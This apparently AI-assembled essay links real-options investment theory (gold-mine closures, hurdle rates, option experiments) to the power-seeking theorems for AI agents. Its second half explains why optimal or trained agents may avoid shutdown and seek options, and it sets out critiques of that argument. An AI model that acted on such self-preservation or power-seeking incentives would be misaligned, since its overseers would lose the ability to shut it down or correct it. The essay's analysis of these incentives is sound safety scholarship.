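Whether patient firms wait longer depends on what stays fixed when the discount rate falls, so theory alone is not enough to answer the question. Data on firms' decisions could show which case is common, but the effect of interest rates is hard to isolate. Rates tend to rise when the economy is strong, which is also when firms want to invest, and a firm's own discount rate may differ from the market's. Researchers know more about how firms respond to uncertainty, because uncertainty varies between industries and firms.

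### Resale losses and uncertainty

The theory has little to explain if firms can resell their equipment for close to what they paid. Chirinko and Schaller (2008), in *The Irreversibility Premium*, cite a study of the depressed US aerospace industry in which used equipment was worth only 30 percent of its replacement cost, after allowing for depreciation. A Swedish study of metalworking machinery found 50 percent. Baley and Blanco (2025), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, estimate a much smaller loss of 12 percent, which is the gap between buying and selling prices that best reproduces the investment patterns of Chilean manufacturers.

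The first two figures come from settings where resale losses are likely to be large, and the third depends on a model. But even a 12 percent loss can make waiting worthwhile, as it would for Pindyck's widget factory.

Ryan Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, studied oil drilling in Texas fields that each had a single operator, so no rival in the same field could drill first or reveal useful information by drilling. Kellogg inferred the expected volatility of oil prices from the prices of options on oil futures, which reflect traders' expectations rather than past price movements. When expected volatility rose, companies reduced drilling by about as much as a model of optimal timing prescribed.

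Chirinko and Schaller also describe research on Italian firms by Guiso and Parigi, who found that uncertainty reduces investment more when firms cannot easily resell their capital. A general dislike of risk would not obviously produce this difference.

Copper mining is a counterexample. Slade (2018) examined when companies went ahead with new mines and at what copper price, and found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the price threshold for many mines. This is possible in theory if a mine takes years to build, because a company that waits for high prices before starting may miss them, while one that starts early can still abandon the mine if prices collapse.

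On balance, the evidence suggests that many firms delay when uncertainty rises. Their response to interest rates is a separate question.

### Gold mines

*When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999), the most detailed study that includes interest rates, examines closing a project instead of starting one. It followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. A mine's owner can shut it when gold is cheap and reopen it later, but both steps cost money. The owner should therefore tolerate some losses before closing, and wait for more than a bare profit before reopening. Between the two trigger prices, the mine stays as it is, whether open or closed.

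The mines largely followed this pattern. As gold fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce between 1988 and 1993, the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. Few reopened when the price recovered. With other factors at their averages, a mine that was open one year had a 91.5 percent chance of being open the next, compared with 16 percent for a closed mine. Some of the closed mines may have been abandoned, but the results were similar when Moel and Tufano excluded 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years in a row.

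Open mines were also more likely to stay open when the gold price was more volatile, whereas a firm that simply recalculated its NPV each year would ignore volatility. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility raised the chance of staying open from 91.5 to 94 percent. Moel and Tufano found no statistically significant effect among closed mines.

Mines were more likely to be open when interest rates were high, as Moel and Tufano had predicted. Their estimates imply that a one-percentage-point rise in the ten-year Treasury yield raises an average mine's chance of being open by about 12 percentage points. But when they include this yield, the price of gold no longer has a significant effect, which is implausible for gold mines. Gold prices and nominal interest rates had a correlation of 0.60 over the decade, so their effects are hard to separate.

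Adjusting prices, costs and interest rates for inflation restores the effect of the gold price. The effect of the interest rate then falls to about 8 percentage points and becomes less certain, with a p-value of 0.057. Even this p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because every mine faced the same Treasury yield in a given year. The sample's 2,056 annual observations of mines therefore include only about ten separate observations of the interest rate.

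It also matters which version of the theory is tested on the mines. Suppose a mine costs $1 million a year to run, never runs out of gold, and can close permanently at no cost, and that the price of gold has a volatility of 20 percent. The table shows how far the mine's yearly revenue must fall before the owner should close it.

| What stays fixed | Close at, r = 2% | Close at, r = 4% |
|---|---|---|
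| Payout rate on gold, at 4% | $0.59 million | $0.50 million |
| Growth of the gold price, at zero | $0.38 million | $0.50 million |

If the payout rate is fixed, a higher interest rate means faster expected growth in the gold price, so the owner has more reason to keep a losing mine open. If expected growth is fixed instead, the owner is in the same position as the shareholders in Quah and Strulovici's bankruptcy example and closes the mine sooner when the interest rate is higher.

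Moel and Tufano's prediction belongs to the first row. Their regressions include the gold lease rate, which owners earn by lending gold and which serves as gold's payout rate, so they compare years with different interest rates but the same payout rate. Their result supports the theory for a traded asset, but it doesn't show what a mine owner would do if they became more patient and still expected the same gold prices.

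Chetty interprets the finding differently. Closing a mine costs money immediately and saves money later, so a high interest rate makes closing less attractive. This effect exists but would have to be very strong to explain the result by itself. In the second row of the table, a rise from 2 to 4 percent would make the owner keep the mine open longer only if closing cost more than nine years' running costs.

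Owners also did not treat each mine as a separate option. An open mine was more likely to stay open if its owner's other mines had low costs, and less likely if its owner had no other mines. Moel and Tufano found no sign that shared facilities explained this, and suspect that owners were using profits from some mines to subsidize weaker ones. An unprofitable mine may therefore stay open because its owner can afford the losses, regardless of the value of waiting.

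### Building permits, stock listings and start-ups

Housing offers a more direct test of whether higher rates can bring investment forward. *Residential Investment and Interest Rates* (Capozza and Li, 2001) models a developer who chooses both when to build on a vacant lot and how much to build. Building houses today rules out building apartments on the same land later. A higher interest rate makes holding the land for a larger project less attractive, so the developer may build something smaller sooner where growth or uncertainty is high.

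Capozza and Li applied the model to residential investment in the 1980s and found that between 25 and 50 percent of their sample lay in the region where investment rises with interest rates. According to Chetty's summary, they estimated how building permits in each US metropolitan area responded to interest rates between 1981 and 1989. The response was most negative where house prices were stable and most positive where they were volatile.

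An option model predicts this pattern, and the comparison between cities makes it more persuasive than a single national correlation. But volatility was not randomly assigned across cities. If cities with volatile house prices also boom more strongly when the national economy expands, their building permits will rise along with interest rates even if no developer thinks about the option to wait.

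Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004) study a much longer period in *Interest Rates and Initial Public Offerings*. They treat a company's first sale of shares to the public as the moment it commits to a large investment, and its age at that moment as the time it waited. In their model, a firm's idea improves with time, but the firm earns nothing until it invests. As in Chetty's model, firms wait longest when interest rates are very low or very high.

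One study used founding dates for 4,221 companies that joined US stock exchanges between 1886 and 2002 to compare the average wait from founding to listing with the average real interest rate in each decade. Its fitted curve gives a wait of about 39 years at a real rate of zero, 27 years at 4 percent and 31 years at 7 percent.

Chetty describes this as the backward-bending relationship that the model predicts, but only the fall in waiting times at low rates is statistically significant. The term that makes the curve rise at high rates has a t-statistic of 1.25, and the analysis is based on twelve averages. The amount of investment by newly listed companies also appears to rise and then fall with the interest rate, but neither the rise nor the fall is significant at the 5 percent level.

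Age at listing is also a rough measure of delay. In *Interest rates and the timing of new production* (2004), Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that few companies would spend decades perfecting a project, and that many profitable firms never list at all. Another explanation for the long waits of the 1950s is that firms that could not list during the Depression or the war would have been old when they finally did, whatever the interest rate. New listings fell from 545 in the 1920s to 231 in the 1930s and stayed below 300 a decade through the 1950s.

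In *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, Hellmann and Puri (2000) compared high-tech start-ups in Silicon Valley with and without venture capital. Those with venture capital brought their products to market faster, especially if they were innovators rather than imitators. Chetty reports that the average start-up took 2.6 years. He argues that venture capitalists speed firms up because they demand a high return, which acts like a high interest rate.

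That interpretation goes beyond the data, which record who financed a firm but not what discount rate it used. Venture capitalists also supply money, advice and contacts, any of which could shorten development. Chetty notes that Hellmann and Puri ran tests to rule out that venture capitalists pick faster firms, but such tests can't separate the effect of a high required return from the effects of this other support.

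### Hurdle rates

Many firms decide on projects by comparing the expected return with a hurdle rate, the minimum return they will accept. Under the NPV rule, the hurdle rate should equal the cost of capital, the return the firm's lenders and shareholders require. In practice it is usually higher. Chetty cites Poterba and Summers, who surveyed the chief executives of large US companies and found hurdle rates two to three times the cost of capital. Chetty concludes that most firms at least implicitly value the option to wait.

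Option value can easily produce hurdle rates of this size. The table shows the return at which a firm should invest in a project with a constant expected cash flow and no running costs, according to the McDonald–Siegel formula.

| Cost of capital | Hurdle rate, σ = 0.2 | Hurdle rate, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| 4% | 8.0% | 11.1% |
| 2% | 5.2% | 8.0% |

At a cost of capital of 4 percent, the correct hurdle rate is two to three times the cost of capital, as in the surveys. But a high hurdle rate is weak evidence of option value because firms have other reasons to set one. Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, in *Sticky Discount Rates*, cite earlier research suggesting that a high hurdle can discipline a company's divisions and stop managers from expanding their own departments at shareholders' expense. Headquarters would also have reason to set a high hurdle if managers exaggerated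 their forecasts.

Chirinko and Schaller try to measure how much of the gap comes from irreversibility. They infer discount rates from when firms invest, rather than asking managers for their hurdle rates. A firm that invests this year instead of next gains a year of extra profit but pays for the capital sooner, so its choice reveals its discount rate. They then compare firms that would find it hard to get rid of unwanted capital with the rest of their sample, which covers 1980 to 2001.

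| Characteristic of the firm | Extra discount rate |
|---|---|
| Capital wears out slowly | 2.2 points |
| Few potential buyers for used capital | 5.1 points |
| Recent downturn across its industry | 5.5 points |
| Very uncertain demand | 7.3 points |
| Few potential buyers and very uncertain demand | 10.8 points |
| Slow wear and a recent industry downturn | 12.6 points |

These premiums are large. The need to discipline managers does not easily explain the pattern, since a company has no obvious reason to distrust its managers more when its machines last longer. Difficulty in borrowing is a stronger rival explanation. Lenders are also wary of firms with uncertain demand and of assets that are hard to resell, so a shortage of cash might make the same firms act as if they discounted heavily. Chirinko and Schaller therefore test for financing constraints separately.

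The premium measures how much irreversibility adds to a firm's discount rate on average, but not how that amount changes with interest rates. Option value and the other explanations make different predictions about that change. If hurdle rates reflect option value, they should fall by more than the cost of capital when it falls. In the table above, a fall in the cost of capital from 8 to 4 percent lowers the hurdle rate by 5.1 points at the lower volatility and 5.6 points at the higher one. A hurdle rate used to discipline managers could instead stay the same for years.

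### Discount rates that rarely change

Fukui and colleagues collected the discount rates that about 1,600 listed companies mentioned in conference calls with investors. The software company Intuit, for example, reported in 2014 that its cost of capital was a little over 9 percent and its hurdle rate 15 percent. The packaging company Ball reported in 2015 that its cost of capital had fallen below 6 percent, while its discount rate had been 9 percent for a long time.

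Only 15 percent of the companies changed their discount rate over a year and a half, and 40 percent over five years. When the real cost of capital rose by one percentage point, the average discount rate rose by only about a quarter of a point within a year and a half, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over longer periods it rose by about two thirds of a point. Large changes in the cost of capital did not produce a proportionally larger response.

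Option value is therefore a poor explanation for how hurdle rates move, even if it explains part of their level. A constant hurdle could still be optimal if uncertainty rose as the cost of capital fell. In the table, the correct hurdle is 8 percent both for a cost of capital of 4 percent with σ = 0.2 and for one of 2 percent with σ = 0.3. But it would take a remarkable coincidence for this to keep so many firms' hurdle rates unchanged for years. Fukui and colleagues suggest that firms keep their rates fixed partly for simplicity, since the cost of capital is hard to estimate. They calculate that keeping the rate fixed costs a firm about 5 percent of its value.

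Firms' slow-moving discount rates weaken most tests of how interest rates affect the timing of investment. In the models, r is the rate the firm uses in its own decisions. A researcher who uses the Treasury yield instead is using a rate that many firms' decisions barely reflect in the short run, so finding no effect is not evidence against the theory. Chetty suggests that opposing effects of interest rates in his model may explain why economists have struggled to find a clear link between interest rates and total investment. If firms do not adjust their discount rates when interest rates change, the link would be weak even without those opposing effects.

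A positive effect of interest rates on investment is also ambiguous. Suppose a firm keeps its nominal hurdle rate fixed at 15 percent while expected inflation rises from 2 to 4 percent. The real return it requires falls from about 13 to 11 percent, so it accepts more projects. Nominal interest rates usually rise with expected inflation, so investment and interest rates will rise together in the data, as on the rising part of Chetty's curve. But the firm has ignored the option to wait, and it invests more because its real discount rate has fallen.

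Fukui and colleagues find this effect when they compare firms that rarely change their discount rates with firms that change them more often. When expected inflation rises by one percentage point, the net investment rate of the first group rises by about 3 points relative to the second. The link disappears for firms in the first group that have just changed their discount rate, which suggests that the unchanged rate causes it.

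This is some of the best evidence on how firms respond to their own discount rates, since it does not require assuming that they adopt the market's. It suggests that a lower real discount rate has the ordinary effect of increasing investment, as the models also predict when a project has fixed cash flows and the firm loses revenue by waiting. But the sample is listed companies, and much of their total investment involves little learning, while Chetty's prediction is about young firms with a lot to learn. Jovanovic and Rousseau likewise report that established companies invest less as interest rates rise, though the effect is not strong.

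Slow-moving discount rates weaken some tests more than others. Firms have more time to adjust their rates over Jovanovic and Rousseau's ten-year averages, but little time in Moel and Tufano's yearly data on gold mines. A test using the rates that firms report would be more reliable. Firms in the more flexible group pass changes in the real cost of capital into their discount rates almost one for one, so researchers could check whether those with the most to learn invest sooner when the rate rises.

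### Stopping problems in the laboratory

An experimenter can choose the discount rate, the volatility and the cost of investing, and so avoid most of the problems with field data. But a session lasts only an hour or two, which is too short for people to discount later payments in the ordinary way. Experimenters therefore often end each round at random. A constant chance of expiry has the same effect on the best investment threshold as a discount rate, as with McDonald and Siegel's risk of losing an opportunity.

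Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson (2009) used this method in *Learning to Wait*. Participants watched a project's value fluctuate and decided when to pay a fixed cost to collect it, knowing that the opportunity could expire at any moment. The experiment compared settings in which the best threshold for investing was slightly, moderately or far above the cost. When it was slightly above, participants invested close to the threshold on average. In the other settings they invested too early, but they waited for higher values when the threshold was higher, and by the last 20 rounds they were investing close to it.

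People can therefore learn the value of waiting from experience, without solving equations. Few firms get dozens of rounds of practice, though, and a company may build only one refinery a decade. The main comparison is also between thresholds that depend on growth, volatility and the risk of expiry together, so it shows that people respond to the overall value of waiting but does not show that they respond correctly to the discount rate.

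A test of the discount rate alone would hold growth and volatility constant and change only the chance of expiry, but participants would have little incentive to respond. With no growth and σ = 0.2, cutting the yearly risk of expiry from 4 to 2 percent raises the best threshold from 2.00 to 2.62 times cost. Someone who kept investing at 2.00 would still earn, on average, over 95 percent of the maximum. An experiment could therefore easily find no response, and firms that leave their hurdle rates unchanged may also lose little by doing so.

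Later experiments have found people waiting too long as well as not long enough. In *Holding on for Too Long?* (2010), Serena Sandri and colleagues asked entrepreneurs and others when to give up a project with uncertain returns. The NPV rule described their choices poorly, and most participants seemed to understand that waiting has value. But most held on to losing projects longer than is optimal under the option model, and entrepreneurs did so about as much as the other participants.

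Regret may be part of the reason people wait. Philipp Strack and Paul Viefers, in *Too Proud to Stop* (2021), found that people were reluctant to accept a payoff below the best one they had already passed up. In a standard option model, the past peak is irrelevant because only the current value affects what might happen next. This kind of waiting doesn't depend on how much a person discounts the future, though it can look like patience.

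## Theorems on power-seeking by patient AI agents

Researchers had long argued that almost any goal would give an intelligent machine reason to stay switched on and gather resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues set out to prove when this holds. Their agent, like the owner of the vacant lot in the earlier example of a Markov decision process, knows its environment and its rewards, and always follows the best plan. Only an outside analyst is uncertain about the rewards, and asks which move is best for most reward functions.

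### POWER in a small maze

Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can move to a dead end, where it remains forever, or enter a room on the left or the right. It cannot return to the start. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, followed by an upper and a lower state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but after one step in the upper state it has to go back down.

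The POWER of a state measures how well an agent starting there could do on average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, and V\*(s) is the total discounted reward from following the best plan from s onward. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

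Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the dead end receives the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. An agent in the right room's lower state can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. In the left room's lower state, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because the agent can visit the upper state only every other step.

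| State | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower state | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Right room, lower state | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Start | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Patience has no consistent effect on POWER. In the left room, POWER falls as the discount factor γ rises, because a patient agent cares that it can't stay in the upper state. At the start, POWER rises with γ, because a short-sighted agent chooses only among the three neighboring states, while a patient agent chooses among all the places where it could settle.

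These scores also depend on the distribution from which the analyst draws the rewards. If only the dead end ever gave a reward, it would have the most POWER of any state the agent could move to. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that does not depend on one distribution.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose some reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, and we then swap the rewards of the two entrances, of the two upper states, and of the two lower states. Every path through the left room has a counterpart in the right room, which now yields what the left path used to yield. The left room now has the right room's old rewards, but the agent can get no more from them there than it could in the right room. Going right is therefore strictly better after the swap.

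Each reward function that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so the first group cannot outnumber the second. Some reward functions favor right both before and after the swap. Suppose the right room's upper state gives a reward of 1, the left room's upper state gives 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Right is better, and stays better after the swap, because the agent can then collect 0.8 at every step on the right but 1 only at every other step on the left.

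"Most" has a precise meaning here. The analyst takes any reward function, lists every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and counts how many versions favor each move. For example, there are 56 ways to place one reward of 1 and one of 0.8 among the eight states, with zeros elsewhere.

| Best first move | Placements, γ = 0.1 | Placements, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 25 |
| Left | 22 | 20 |
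| Dead end | 12 | 11 |

Turner and colleagues prove that this count is at least as high for right as for left, for any reward function and discount factor. The same holds in any environment where the possible paths after one move include a relabeled copy of the paths after another, provided the agent can reach the states on those paths only by making one of the two moves. Under similar conditions, the move with more options also leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions.

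The theorem guarantees only that going right at least ties with going left. In this example, they tie until γ exceeds 0.25. Below that, the agent cares so little about later steps that being unable to stay in the left room's upper state hardly matters.

When γ is zero, the agent moves to whichever of its three neighboring states, the dead end and the two entrances, has the highest reward. If all rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each neighbor has a one-in-three chance of being the best, whatever lies beyond it. A fully short-sighted agent therefore shows no tendency to keep its options open. With uniform rewards and full patience, the agent has a 47 percent chance of going right, a 29 percent chance of going left and a 24 percent chance of going to the dead end.

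### Avoiding shutdown

The comparison with the dead end matters most for AI safety because many models represent shutting an agent down as a dead end. The symmetry argument that holds for every discount factor does not cover this comparison, because the two paths don't match. An agent that goes right must spend one step in the entrance before it can settle, while one that goes to the dead end receives the dead end's reward from the first step.

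The difference can reverse the count. Suppose six of the eight states have reward 1 and the other two have reward 0, so the zeros can be placed in 28 ways. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, there are 7 placements in which the dead end is optimal and going right is not, and 6 in which the opposite is true. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes the theorems as showing that shutdown has the lower count in comparisons like this at every discount factor, but this example is an exception.

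Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future. This is the limiting case of full patience, and a single step in the entrance doesn't affect the agent's average. In the example with two zeros, going right then wins by 7 to 1.

Their theorem for this case compares the sets of states, or cycles of states, where an agent could end up. If one set includes a relabeled copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining possibilities, then at least as many reward functions favor ending up in the larger set. An agent with several places to settle therefore tends not to settle in any particular one, though it may still pass through that place, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room. An agent cannot pass through a dead end, so it tends to avoid dead ends entirely.

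In Pac-Man, for instance, going left may immediately kill a player who is next to a ghost, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of other outcomes reachable. If the rules stay the same but other reward functions replace the usual score, surviving is optimal on average for most of those functions.

POWER changes continuously with γ, so a move that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so for an agent that is not perfectly patient, provided γ is close enough to 1. The corresponding result about optimal moves doesn't automatically carry over. In the example with two zeros, the dead end still wins by 7 to 6 when γ is 0.999. Turner and colleagues leave this question to future work.

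That example depends on exact ties in average reward. If there are no ties, the move with the highest average reward is also best for every γ close enough to 1. How close depends on how much reward the agent gives up first. Suppose the dead end has a reward of 0.9, the right room's upper state has a reward of 1, and all other states have none. The agent should choose the dead end if γ is below 0.9 and go right if it is above. Avoiding shutdown is like an investment here, because the agent goes one step without reward to get a slightly higher reward at every later step.

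A move that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, with full patience and uniformly distributed rewards, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first move is optimal with a probability of one third, because for most reward functions it is a detour. The two measures can differ because a few very good cases can raise POWER, which is how well an agent can do on average, while the probability depends only on how often a move is best.

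### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorems apply to agents that see their whole environment and act optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely meet either condition, and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

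Turner initially drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction goes well beyond a proof that optimal agents tend to avoid dead ends, since taking over the world also requires the ability to do it and a benefit that outweighs the downsides and risks.

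*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that agents are optimal with the assumption that they are retargetable, meaning that changing their settings, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. For example, if Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders. An agent that chose the best outcome would survive in the other four. A program that picked one of the three outcomes at random would also survive two times out of three, so survival can be more common even when the agent is not optimal. The result would not apply to a program that always chose death, whatever its settings, because that program would not be retargetable.

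In general, if every setting that leads to one outcome has n distinct variants that lead to another kind of outcome, at least n times as many settings lead to the second kind as to the first. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. An early learning algorithm could not find its way out of the first room in the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards would have made it leave. A better explorer can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room.

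This version covers many more kinds of agent, but it still counts settings, and developers do not choose settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli also caution in a footnote that although reward changes a neural network during training, this does not ensure that the trained network will pursue reward in new situations. Turner had already told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective was an unnatural frame for producing the properties people want from advanced AI.

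Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to include the effect of training. They consider only goals that fit an agent's behavior during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit its behavior on those levels. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

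Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects one of the fitting goals at random. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue to states it has never seen. Training does not limit how the agent values those states, so the symmetry argument applies to them. If n of them qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 percent.

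More states qualify when the agent is more patient. The agent must be able to revisit a state often enough, and soon enough, for its discounted visits to add up to more than one immediate visit. A state in which the agent can stay forever qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps when γ is 0.9, or within 459 steps when γ is 0.99. Under this model, a more patient agent therefore has more reasons to keep running.

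This result depends partly on how the model treats shutdown. In the maze, the dead end gives its reward at every step, but Krakovna and Kramar let the shutdown state give its reward only once. They also assume that no reward is negative, so an agent never shuts down to escape future losses. The most important assumption, however, is that the agent's goal is chosen at random from the fitting goals. If training favors simple goals, or goals close to the intended one, the share of possible goals that lead an agent to avoid shutdown is a poor guide to the chance that a trained system will do so. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among those they would like future work to relax.

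*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that the 2021 theorems show how seemingly power-seeking behavior can be optimal for an agent that places no value on power itself, but do not establish that arbitrary learned policies or deployed systems seek power.

### What counting can show

*What power seeking theorems do not show* was Thorstad's first criticism of the theorems, and his 2026 paper develops three objections. One is that the theorems address the wrong step in the argument for catastrophe. They suggest that an agent would resist shutdown, but not that its goals would lead it to disempower humanity. Even an agent that wanted to save the whales would do better by staying switched on.

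His second objection is that the count depends on how the analyst divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. With uniformly distributed rewards, even three such states have a POWER of 3/4, more than the 2/3 in the right room. If a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, as one could reply, then the number of states doesn't predict what it will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

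This objection is strong against counts in which each state can have any reward, but weaker if rewards depend on features of the world that people have independent reason to care about. Turner and Tadepalli use rewards of this kind in part of their Montezuma's Revenge example, where the reward depends on how many keys, swords and other items the agent holds. Splitting one room into a hundred states would not change the count, because it would not add any items. The analyst still has to decide which features to include.

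Thorstad's third objection concerns how agents acquire their values. A person who helps an old woman across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of reassigning that person's values among these four acts would favor a crime, but the person's decency is not a matter of luck. Adding more possible crimes would raise that share without making the person more dangerous. Thorstad argues that a capable AI trained on reasonably good data would similarly be unlikely to acquire a random reassignment of its values. Krakovna and Kramar answer this only in part, since they let training rule out some goals but treat the rest as equally likely. The disagreement is therefore mainly about training, which the theorems do not model.

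Another philosopher, Gallow (2024), assumes for the sake of argument in *Instrumental Divergence* that an AI's desires are random, and still finds that less follows than many people think. He distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to gather resources first. This example depends on the AI being impatient, since gathering resources takes time.

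Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival or gathering resources. His finding of a bias toward having more choices agrees with the results of Turner and colleagues, but he does not think that having more choices amounts to power in the ordinary sense.

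Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. His agents move through a decision tree and care only about the final outcome, so they have no discount factor and, like fully patient agents, do not mind delay. He defines one position as more powerful than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, plus some more. He proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, as long as no outcome is more likely than another to be the favorite and no goal is ruled out in advance. Staying running is usually more powerful than shutdown in this sense, because a running agent can still do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been shut down.

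Most real options, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. In his example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely at 11 percent each, or raise the chance of one to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that likes every outcome but one will rule out the bad one, while an agent that likes only one outcome will make it more likely, so neither position is more powerful for both agents. The earlier example in which the dead end beat the right room is similar, since six of the eight states gave a payoff of 1 and the agent had little to gain from extra options.

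Tarsney expects his result to predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power is useful for almost every goal, so the problem of ranking mostly disappears. He thinks the result may predict little where many agents hold power and competing for it has significant downsides.

Having power in his sense does not always mean taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, they each have absolute power over the order. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different outcomes and refuse to defer to each other.

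## The same decision in both frameworks

In both real options theory and the power-seeking theorems, the value of a position is the average, across possibilities, of the best outcome it allows in each. In real options theory the possibilities are facts the investor will learn later, while in the theorems they are goals an agent might have. The formulas are nearly identical, but greater patience changes behavior for different reasons in the two cases.

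### Menus and reward functions

A diner who books a table for next week may prefer a restaurant that serves both steak and fish to one that serves only steak or only fish. A fixed ranking of the two dishes cannot explain this, because someone who always preferred steak would gain nothing from having fish on the menu. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among menus, which are sets of items from which a person will later pick one.

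Kreps assumed that a person never ranks a menu below a smaller menu contained in it. He also assumed that if adding an item to a menu gains nothing, it still gains nothing once the menu has grown. He proved that such a person ranks menus as if by the formula

U(A) = sum over tastes t of p(t) × [highest u(a, t) among items a in menu A],

where p(t) is the probability of having taste t when the time comes to choose, and u(a, t) is the value of item a to someone with that taste. Suppose the diner has two equally likely future tastes. Under one, steak is worth 10 and fish 4. Under the other, steak is worth 2 and fish 8. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 6, whichever dish it is, and a menu with both is worth 9.

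The average value that underlies POWER has the same form. An agent in state s chooses among the paths it can follow from there, and each path f has a total discounted reward V(f, R) under a reward function R:

Average V\*(s) = sum over reward functions R of p(R) × [highest V(f, R) among paths f from s].

For a continuous range of reward functions, an integral replaces the sum. POWER subtracts the present reward and converts the result to an average per step.

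| | Kreps's menu value | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| What the chooser picks from | Items on a menu | Paths from a state |
| What the formula averages over | The person's possible future tastes | Reward functions the agent might have |
| What the chooser knows when picking | Their taste | The reward function |

In both formulas, the choice comes before the averaging. A diner who had to order today would instead average each dish's value over the two tastes and then pick the dish with the higher average, which is 6. Choosing later adds 3 to that value.

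Turner, Smith and colleagues prove in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), an earlier version of their work on power-seeking, that a state has the lowest possible POWER, equal to the average reward, exactly when only one path leads from it. This corresponds to a menu with one item. They also show that some paths are redundant. An agent that can stay in either of two states gains nothing from a path that alternates between them, just as an item that is never the single best adds nothing to a menu.

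Choices among menus cannot distinguish a likely taste from a strong one. Suppose the diner will want steak with a probability of only one fifth, in which case steak is worth 25 and fish 10. Otherwise, steak is worth 1.25 and fish 5. All three menus have the same values as before. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* shows that choices among menus of lotteries identify the set of possible tastes but not their probabilities. Ahn and Sarver (2013) identify the probabilities too, by combining choices among menus with what people later pick from them. If the diner orders steak half the time, the original description is right. Their method requires people to anticipate their later choices correctly, but they also work out how someone who overlooks some future tastes behaves.

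POWER mixes probability and strength in the same way. Multiplying one reward function by ten doesn't change the agent's best path, but it gives that function ten times as much influence on the average. It doesn't affect the share of reward functions that favor a move, which depends only on which path is best and corresponds to how often the diner orders steak.

Kreps's diner chooses once, while an agent in an MDP keeps choosing. If the agent's rewards never change, treating a whole path as one item removes this difference. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski) extends Kreps's model to a person who remains uncertain about future tastes, using Bellman equations like those for an MDP. Flexibility is worth more to this person than to an agent with fixed rewards. Suppose two states have rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the rewards are fixed, an agent can average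 2/3 per step by choosing the better state and staying there, so it gains nothing from being able to switch later. If the rewards were redrawn at every step, an agent that could switch would still average 2/3, but one that had to stay would average only 1/2 after the first step.

### Choosing between two projects

An investor can start one of two projects at no cost, but starting one rules out the other. One project pays $150 a year forever and the other pays $50 a year forever. Each is equally likely to be the better one, and the investor will learn next year which one pays more.

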